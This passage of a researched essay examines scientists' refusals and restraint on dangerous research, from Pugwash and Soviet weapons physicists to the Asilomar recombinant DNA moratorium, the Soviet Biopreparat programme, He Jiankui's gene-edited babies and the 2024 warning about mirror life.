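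Pugwash probably helped two governments that already had reasons to make a deal. The separate American-Soviet talks continued as a study group on disarmament, which discussed missile defence before the two countries limited it by treaty in 1972. A membership list at the National Security Archive includes Kissinger on the American side and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who also headed Soviet Pugwash, as chairman of the Soviet side. Anything the group achieved depended on having members whom their governments trusted.

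### Rotblat, Kapitsa and Sakharov

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. By his own account, quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he resigned as soon as he learned, late that year, that the Germans had given up their effort. An interview summary at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, gives a slightly different reason, that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. In both versions, his willingness to work on the bomb depended on the German threat.

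Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes how Rotblat was treated when he left the project. The authorities had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, and he was under orders not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The order probably mattered most to the project, because it kept his reasons from people who might have shared them. But he could return to Britain and resume his career. He later helped found Pugwash, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

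In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. A few others, such as the physicist Lise Meitner, had declined to join. The laboratory tested its first bomb in July 1945, about seven months after Rotblat left, and there is no sign that his departure delayed the test.

Petr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. In August 1945 the government put him on the committee for the Soviet atomic bomb under Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief. Within months Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria didn't understand the science and that the project relied too heavily on copying the Americans. He asked to leave the committee, and Stalin let him go in December.

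Kapitsa's letters to Stalin read like a quarrel about management, so they are weak evidence of a moral objection, though it would have been foolish to tell Stalin of one. In 1946 Kapitsa lost the institute he directed. Aleksandrov replaced him, the institute worked for the bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Kapitsa spent years experimenting at his country house before he got the institute back in 1955. By 1960 he was back in favour, and he and Aleksandrov were in the same Soviet delegation at the Moscow Pugwash conference.

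Andrei Sakharov worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs for two decades. During that time he argued against atmospheric tests, and in 1962 he tried and failed to stop one he considered redundant. That year he also urged the minister to revive the idea of a treaty that exempted underground tests. If this advice helped, it was probably his most useful contribution to arms control, and he could give it only because he was still designing bombs.

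Sakharov's weapons career ended in 1968, when officials barred him from secret work after his essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In 1975 the Soviet government refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, it banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he remained until December 1986. Between 1968 and 1986, the Soviet stockpile grew from under 10,000 nuclear warheads to roughly 40,000.

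Sakharov's colleagues gave him a little protection. Forty members of the Academy signed a letter condemning him in 1973, but Kapitsa refused to sign, and the Academy never expelled Sakharov. Even a state-affiliated professional body could keep a dissident as a member, although the Academy didn't defend his right to speak.

### China's twenty-five-year absence

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first conference in 1957 and returned in 1958, 1959 and 1960. Gordon Barrett, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, describes how foreign-relations officials selected, prepared and debriefed him. By autumn 1960 the officials had concluded that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash. They still sent a delegation to Moscow that November, mainly to appear friendly with the Soviet Union, but China then stayed away for 25 years.

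China was building a bomb, which it tested in October 1964, and it opposed a non-proliferation treaty because it saw the treaty as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. The American group also distanced itself from Eaton because his pro-Soviet statements were hurting it at home, and Chinese officials took this as evidence that "reactionary" Americans controlled the conferences.

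Pugwash scientists kept trying to restore contact with China. In 1965 the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin helped plan an informal meeting in Ghana that would not use the Pugwash name, but a coup in February 1966 removed the Ghanaian president who had supported it. In July 1979 Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash, arranged to bump into Zhou in the canteen at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou told him that returning would cause too many difficulties for the moment, but that China might come back to one of the large conferences. Zhou led a delegation to the 1985 conference in Brazil, and Beijing hosted the conference in 1991.

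According to a review of Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022), the book portrays scientists like Zhou mainly as emissaries of the state, though their trips also allowed real scientific exchange. Zhou supported the case against attending in 1960, but Barrett suspects this reflected the political mood more than Zhou's own opinion. China's absence is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but it provides almost no evidence of what Chinese physicists thought about nuclear weapons.

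### The Student Pugwash pledge

Student Pugwash USA, an offshoot of Pugwash, began offering a refusal pledge in the mid-1990s, though Pugwash itself never asked its participants to sign one. Signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment" and to consider the ethics of their work before they act.

This is a conscience pledge, though a vague one. It doesn't name a technology, and the word "intended" allows an engineer who believes that nuclear weapons prevent wars to sign it and design warheads. Rotblat could have signed it in 1944 and still gone to Los Alamos, since he wanted the bomb to deter Hitler. Students also sign before anyone has offered them such work, and nobody seems to have followed them to see who later turned down a job.

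### The four tests

| Case | Able to do the work? | Refusal kept? | Left unreplaced? | Project changed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pugwash conferences | Many were | Nobody promised to refuse | Nobody left | Perhaps, through advice on the test ban |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Yes | Yes | The laboratory managed without him | No |
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Yes | Yes, though his motive is unclear | No, Aleksandrov took over his institute | No visible delay |
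| Sakharov, 1968 | Yes | Officials removed him | No, others kept designing bombs | No, but his earlier advice may have helped the test ban |
| Student Pugwash pledge | Mostly not yet | Unknown | Unknown | No known case |

The three physicists' cases are poor evidence of what a mass refusal would do. Each man left on his own, and none could recruit colleagues openly, so a programme with thousands of staff had little trouble carrying on. The cases are better evidence of what happens to individuals who refuse. Rotblat lost some luggage and, for a while, his reputation. Kapitsa lost his institute for nine years, and Sakharov spent nearly seven years in exile.

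Advising the government was safer for a Soviet physicist than publicly refusing to work on the bomb, and possibly more effective, but only people the party trusted could do it. Topchiev had to follow his directives to stay trusted, and a public refusal would have ended his access at once. An American physicist could refuse and still lobby Congress afterwards.

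## The Asilomar moratorium and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike the physicists who left Cold War weapons programmes, who mostly went alone, a whole field of biologists stopped certain experiments together in 1974. About seven months later they resumed most of them under safety rules, and scientists have held up the episode as a model of self-restraint ever since. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme around the same techniques. Two of the biologists it sent to the meeting that ended the halt came from an institute that took part in the programme.

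Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium given this DNA passes copies to its descendants and can gain a new ability, such as making human insulin or surviving an antibiotic.

### The letter of July 1974

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His group would then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. That autumn Berg postponed the step involving *E. coli*.

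By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and produced *E. coli* that carried resistance to two antibiotics. After Boyer talked about the work at a conference that June, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people to stop.

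In July, Berg and ten co-signers published a letter asking scientists around the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that they did not already have
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" also asked scientists to think carefully before linking animal DNA to plasmids. It asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

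The signers were giving up work they could do better than almost anyone. Cohen's motives were mixed. After learning that the committee had no plasmid experts, he had threatened to write his own letter before Berg invited him to sign. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who didn't sign, sent hundreds of biologists a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun.

Elsewhere the halt was not entirely voluntary. In France, the agency that reviewed research grants imposed a similar one that summer. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained that the Americans could have written "less pompously". He particularly objected that the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the letter by mistake, which made his long-standing research look forbidden.

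### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists.

They did not agree easily. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the halt to end without the strict rules one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the biologists, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, this made them more determined to finish the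 job themselves. When Berg called for a show of hands just before lunch on the last day, only four or five people opposed the statement. They included Watson and Cohen, another of the letter's eleven signers.

The statement replaced the halt with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary careful laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that some experiments should not go ahead for the time being. The organisers published the rules that June in *Science*, as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

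NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not relax them much until the end of 1978.

Five of the foreign guests came from Moscow. Aleksandr Bayev led the delegation. He, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrei Mirzabekov worked at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Molecular Biology, while Mikhail Kolosov and Yuri Berlin worked at the Academy's Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry. After the final vote, a Soviet spokesman, whom Fredrickson identifies as Bayev, told the meeting that the scientific community could still be undivided in a politically divided world. His remarks also left a wistful impression that Soviet molecular biology had fallen behind.

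### Why biologists kept the halt

Nobody seems to have documented a breach of the moratorium. A biologist could have done one of the forbidden experiments quietly, but she would have gained little. Academic scientists compete for credit, which they can claim only by publishing their work for others to check. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it in a journal, in front of reviewers from the same small field.

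Only a few laboratories had the enzymes and skills needed for recombinant DNA work, and many of their leaders attended the Asilomar meeting. The laboratories depended on a handful of public funders. NIH funded much of the American work and helped to pay for a leading laboratory in Paris, while the Medical Research Council largely funded the British laboratories. Once NIH had adopted the rules, an American biologist who ignored them could lose her grant.

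The halt was also short. It lasted 32 weeks, from the press conference in July 1974 to the vote at Asilomar, and covered two kinds of experiment in a field with plenty of others. Biologists who observed it therefore couldn't fall far behind any who didn't. They also had some self-interest in observing it, since the people most likely to catch an engineered germ were those who worked with it. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that the participants accepted their own rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

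A few years before the moratorium, researchers in much the same field kept another promise less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worked with hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. NIH agreed to share such cultures only with researchers who signed a memorandum promising to take precautions, but a number of those who signed didn't take them. NIH's biohazards committee could do little about outsiders who broke their word, because it had authority only over NIH's own laboratories. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that the biologists of 1974 were not unusually good at keeping promises. It probably helped the moratorium that everyone was watching and that funders soon took over the rules.

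Because enforcement worked through funders, a company spending its own money could ignore NIH. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

Still, the halt does well on the four tests. The people who stopped could have done the work, they kept their word as far as anyone knows, nobody openly did the experiments in their place, and the research resumed under new rules.

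### The origin and size of Biopreparat

On 24 April 1974, a week after Berg's committee met in Massachusetts, a Soviet agency issued the order that created Biopreparat. Biopreparat resembled an ordinary civilian organisation for the microbiological industry, but it managed the large civilian side of a secret weapons programme. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former staff. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for their 2012 history of the programme, and each later published a shorter account.

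The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The United States gave up its own in November 1969, and Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with a key role in persuading President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger to do so. Like the test-ban scientists, Meselson influenced policy by advising officials rather than by leading a refusal to do weapons work.

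*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. Soviet diplomats were then negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The Soviet Union signed in April 1972, and the convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

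The idea of using genetic engineering to develop weapons came largely from scientists who needed money. Until 1964 the Soviet leadership had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and his opponents could do real genetics only by hiding in physics and chemistry institutes. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, gives the main role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and party member who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would never catch up with the West and concluded that only the military would fund the attempt. He is said to have remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.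 General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the existing programme, did have such an interest, and he argued for the new programme inside the General Staff.

The Soviet plan also served civilian biology. A secret edict in 1971 ordered the military work, and another in 1974 promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry.

The programme as a whole had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to start making weapons, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a page on the website of the bookseller Abbey's, quotes a review of the 2012 history that puts employment at up to 65,000 people, apparently over the programme's whole life from 1928 to 1992.

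One aim of the Soviet programme was to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg and his co-signers had asked the world's biologists not to do. But Leitenberg found that in 1990 the programme's stockpiles still consisted of genetically unmodified strains.

### What its scientists knew and could refuse

Under Stalin, the secret police arrested microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories, where a few chose to stay after their release. By the 1970s the state used gentler methods, assigning the work by decree to entire institutes, including five in the Academy of Sciences. Biopreparat also took over existing plants and their staff, so some people probably became weapons workers without applying for a job. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes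 a bargain in which molecular biologists agreed to make weapons in return for much larger budgets.

The Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov directed and which had sent Kolosov and Berlin to Asilomar, was one of the five. A later director has confirmed its role, though he describes the purpose as protecting the country from biological threats. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the weapons programme, but he doesn't name them. The institute's role does not prove what Kolosov or Berlin did or knew.

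Scientists inside the secret laboratories knew that they were working on weapons. All those Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but a scientist who believed it had a reason to continue. Even if she would gladly have kept a pledge to stop once the Americans did, the pledge would have failed because she had no way of learning that they had already stopped.

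After November 1969, the American government used a double agent to pass the Soviets messages about a covert American programme that didn't exist. The White House found out only in early 1971. Leitenberg later questioned Soviet officials and senior weapons scientists about the deception and concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

There is much less evidence about refusal. A scientist who politely turned down an offer would have left no public record, and some may well have done so. Refusing in public meant revealing a programme whose existence the state denied. The party also had to approve appointments to scientific posts, from institute directors down to librarians, so a reputation for being difficult could end a career without any formal punishment. Older biologists remembered worse treatment, and Bayev himself had spent much of the time between 1937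 and 1954 in labour camps and internal exile.

### How the secret came out

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons facility but couldn't prove it. The Russian government didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. The two governments asked Moscow to shut it down in March 1990 and raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. After the Soviet Union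 collapsed, the United States pressed President Boris Yeltsin into publicly admitting the programme's existence in 1992. Yeltsin promised to abolish it but left the officers who ran it in their posts.

Pasechnik damaged the programme more by defecting than he could have by resigning, because he told governments with some influence over Moscow what he knew. His institute could replace him but could not take back what he had revealed. The programme still continued for more than two years after he defected, and it might have lasted much longer if the Soviet Union had not collapsed.

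Funding later provided some leverage, as it had at Asilomar. American and European governments paid to convert the facilities of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian research, which gave outsiders access to inspect them. The Defence Ministry's three main biological laboratories had still not opened to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials returned to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

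### Accidents and weapons

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" meeting that people treat as a model. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists in a small field can pause their work for some months and then accept rules that take time and money to follow, but it is poor evidence about weapons, because nobody there wanted the outcome they were trying to prevent.

An epidemic from a Californian laboratory would have hurt careful biologists as well as careless ones. Each could therefore prefer stopping to racing, as long as the others stopped too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which everyone does best by cooperating if they trust the rest to cooperate. A public letter and a meeting can be enough to secure cooperation in such a case.

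A weapons laboratory is meant to produce something harmful, and a government may gain more from having one when other countries hold back. Soviet planners valued weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against, so American restraint made theirs more useful. This situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Trust doesn't solve that problem. The usual remedies are inspection and punishment, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

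The enforcement that worked on academic biologists also did not work on Biopreparat. Its staff didn't need to publish the secret work to be paid, and their funder was the state that had ordered it. They could have followed every Asilomar rule, since containment protects people making a weapon just as well as people studying a gene. An agreement among AI developers to delay a system they fear losing control of would have something in common with Asilomar, but a pledge against autonomous weapons has to deal with governments that want the weapons.

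The organisers of the 1975 meeting kept weapons off the agenda. The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists no session on them, though a document accompanying the final statement mentioned them weakly. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, quotes Berg as saying, late in life, "We didn't discuss biological warfare." David Baltimore, another organiser, admitted that they had "somewhat naively" believed there was a treaty that everyone kept.

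Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who thinks the omission was political. In her view, the conference was meant to support NIH's plan for voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to exclude questions about military, industrial and medical uses. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the consensus among participants at a reunion 25 years later was that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. If so, the near-unanimous vote depended partly on leaving out military uses, on which agreement would have been hardest to enforce.

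Asilomar's defenders can reply that the meeting was never meant to bind weapons laboratories. Its stated purpose was to deal with accidental hazards, governments already had a treaty on biological weapons, and 150 biologists had no authority over the Soviet General Staff. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames the meeting for Biopreparat, but people who accept it can't also cite Asilomar as proof that a pledge against weapons would hold.

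Putting weapons on the agenda probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme either. Bayev could have safely endorsed the convention, because his government had signed it, and his endorsement would have reassured his Western colleagues.

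## Human embryo editing and mirror life, where Chinese biologists were part of the debate

Soviet biologists came to Asilomar as guests at a meeting Americans had called. Chinese biologists have had a larger part in two more recent debates about what their field should refuse to do. One is about editing the genes of human embryos that will become children. A Chinese researcher broke the norm against this in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The other is about mirror life, which nobody has made yet and which would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in every known living thing.

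### The 2015 summit

CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, which lets researchers disable or replace a gene. If doctors use it on a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change, but a change to an embryo can pass to the descendants of the person it becomes. In April 2015 a group in Guangzhou reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

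That December, the US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted a meeting of scientists in Washington to discuss the technique (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018). The organising committee supported laboratory research but concluded that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy (reprinted in Issues in Science and Technology, *On Human Gene Editing*). It said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the purpose. It judged that no proposed use met these conditions yet and advised revisiting the question regularly (quoted in Relias Media, *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*).

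This was a refusal norm rather than a pledge, because nobody signed a promise. It was also slightly ambiguous, because a researcher in a hurry could read a February 2017 report from another committee of the US academies as encouragement. The committee concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions and after much more research.

### He Jiankui's experiment and the people who knew

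He Jiankui (He is the surname), a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had studied at Rice and Stanford universities in the United States and had two genetics companies. *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes how two couples came to the campus on 10 June 2017 to hear about an experiment that no researcher had dared to conduct.

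The trial enrolled couples in which the man had HIV. The team tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Fertility clinics could already keep fathers from passing on HIV by washing their sperm, so the editing put the children at risk for little benefit. In late November 2018, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. A third child was born in 2019.

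The experiment was much less secret than it first seemed. Cohen found that a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui had listed five dozen people outside the study who had known about the experiment or suspected it. According to RNZ (2019), they included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility specialist and at least one Chinese politician.

Some scientists who knew of He Jiankui's work objected privately. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports, from Craig Mello's emails, that the University of Massachusetts scientist learned of the pregnancy from He Jiankui and disapproved, but stayed on as an adviser to one of the companies. The evidence about Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser at Rice, is more disputed. *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*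 (Williams) relays a report that Deem regularly received data about the research subjects during the trial, but Deem denies this through his lawyers. Stanford investigated three faculty members who had dealt with He Jiankui and cleared them of wrongdoing.

### Why the norm did not stop him

People who knew of He Jiankui's plans had no obvious place to report them. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, found that they defended their silence by citing doubts about what he intended, confidentiality and the lack of any global body in charge. These excuses had some merit. An American professor who had heard a rumour about a clinic in Shenzhen would have had to work out which Chinese office to write to, and would have risked accusing a colleague over a plan he had already dropped. But a letter to the university or the health ministry would have taken little effort,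 and nobody seems to have sent one in time.

The rules in China were also weak. Since 2003 the health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for reproduction, but the ban carried no criminal penalty. AP's *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies* noted at the time that China outlawed human cloning but not specifically gene editing. Funders had little influence over someone who had his own companies, although some documents suggested that public money had paid for part of the work.

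The desire for credit also worked against restraint. In 1974, the wish to publish had helped keep molecular biologists to their moratorium, but He Jiankui wanted to publish and apparently expected admiration for being first. His colleagues withheld that credit, but only after the gene-edited twins had been born.

Embryo editing needs only one willing team with a fertility clinic, whereas the hypothetical weapons project needed 40 willing people. Suppose 300 teams in the world could do it, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the norm over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 300 and the 1% are invented, but other plausible figures lead to the same conclusion. When many small groups can each do the work alone, at least one will probably break a norm that nearly all of them respect.

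### Condemnation, prison and new laws

On 26 November 2018, the day news of the gene-edited babies broke, 122 Chinese scientists published an online statement calling the experiment crazy. They complained that ethical review had existed in name only and asked the authorities to legislate quickly. The statement was a petition, and a fairly bold one because the government had not yet reached a verdict. Three days later the government ordered the team to stop work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, 2018).

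The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. Provincial investigators concluded that he had organised the project on his own for fame and money. The finding suited the institutions around him, but it fits poorly with the list of people who knew about the project.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, and found that they had forged ethics papers. He Jiankui got three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Prosecutors had little law to work with, and a licensed doctor who edited an embryo might have escaped this charge, so legislators then passed laws to fill the gap.

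| Date | Chinese rule | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Health ministry standards for fertility clinics | Forbid altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, without a criminal penalty |
| January 2021 | Civil Code, article 1009 | Requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law, respect ethics and not endanger health |
| March 2021 | New offence in the Criminal Law | Punishes implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases |
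| February 2023 | Measures on ethics review | Extend review requirements from medical institutions to universities and research institutes |
| July 2024 | Science ministry guidelines on genome editing | Rule out clinical use of heritable editing for now |

A Chinese team that repeated the experiment today would risk prison under a law written to punish such work, but it is unclear whether inspectors would notice in time. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, reports that a leading Chinese medical university is investigating the death of a young girl in an experimental trial. The trial did not edit embryos, so it broke no ban on heritable changes, but the undisclosed death suggests that ordinary oversight of gene editing still has gaps.

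Russia offers a smaller example of the same pattern. In June 2019 the Moscow geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he also wanted to implant edited embryos. Foreign scientists objected, but he kept talking about it until the Russian health ministry called the idea premature that autumn. He doesn't seem to have gone ahead. In both countries, the researcher treated the profession's clear opposition as advice until an official agreed with it.

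### The moratorium that some scientists would not sign

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing. Four of them worked in China. They wanted governments to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its reasons with other countries and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy.

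Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, declined to sign the call for a moratorium because she thought it mostly repeated what scientists had been saying for years, and she preferred strict regulation. David Baltimore, who had chaired the organising committees of both summits, also opposed it, worrying that a firm prohibition would be hard to undo as the science improved. Others asked who would enforce a moratorium and who would decide when to lift it. Paul Berg, who had organised Asilomar with Baltimore, signed.

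The critics had a point about enforcement. He Jiankui had already ignored a consensus, and it is hard to believe that calling it a moratorium would have stopped him. But the supporters were right that the wording mattered. Under "irresponsible to proceed until", a researcher can argue that the conditions have now been met, and his friends may wonder whether he is right. A flat "no, until 2024" leaves much less room for that doubt. The 2019 call was also addressed to governments, which could punish a breach.

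Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium, although many ban the practice individually. Commercial pressure has since grown. In 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, while the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Its founders say they won't proceed unless they can show it is safe. So the next serious test of the norm may well come from the United States.

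### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these. Its internal chemistry would work normally, but its surface would have the wrong shape for much of what usually attacks bacteria.

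In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it, but it could still feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say that most of them began as sceptics but came to think widespread lethal infections were plausible. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones engineered to depend on laboratory food, without compelling evidence that they wouldn't pose this danger.

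By first affiliation, 26 of the 38 authors worked in the United States, four in Britain, three in China, and one each in France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore. None worked in Russia or South Korea. The three in China were Chenli Liu and Xinguang Zhu, both at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. Tianjin University publicised the warning on its website, which it probably would not have done if the authorities had disliked it.

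Adamala and colleagues devoted most of the text to requests. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to pay for it. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than natural ones and could be useful as drugs.

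Some of them had research of their own to give up, including Kate Adamala, the first author. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation granted $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders backed related projects. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. Adamala had worked on the American one and stopped pursuing the goal.

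The sacrifice was not enormous, since they gave up a distant aim and could keep most of their methods, but they did more than sign a pledge. They were also people who could have done the work, if anybody could.

The danger of mirror life is still in dispute. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. But computer simulations from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Experiments on individual mirror molecules could settle part of this dispute without anyone building a mirror bacterium, and the centre is offering grants for them.

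### What Chinese laboratories have said and done

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who runs the best-known Chinese laboratory in the field, did not sign the warning. His group makes mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and transcribe it into RNA. They took nearly four years to synthesise one protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 they have been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell.

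According to the abstract of *Mirror-Image Life* (Ball, 2023), Zhu aimed in 2023 to assemble such components into cell-like entities that could replicate and metabolise. By September 2025 he was stressing that any mirror organism was far off. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and that a moratorium on basic research would be as premature as banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He expects a mirror ribosome to speed up the search for drugs.

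Zhu did accept some restraint. He would treat the first ordinary cell that scientists assemble from natural parts as a checkpoint. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to make, he thinks governments would still have time to write rules after that, and would know more by then.

Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors and a founder of a company that explores mirror proteins, would set the limit on research earlier. Making a mirror cell requires both the mirror molecules and a method for assembling a cell. Oehm argues that if the limit were just before the final bad outcome, even a small breach would be dangerous.

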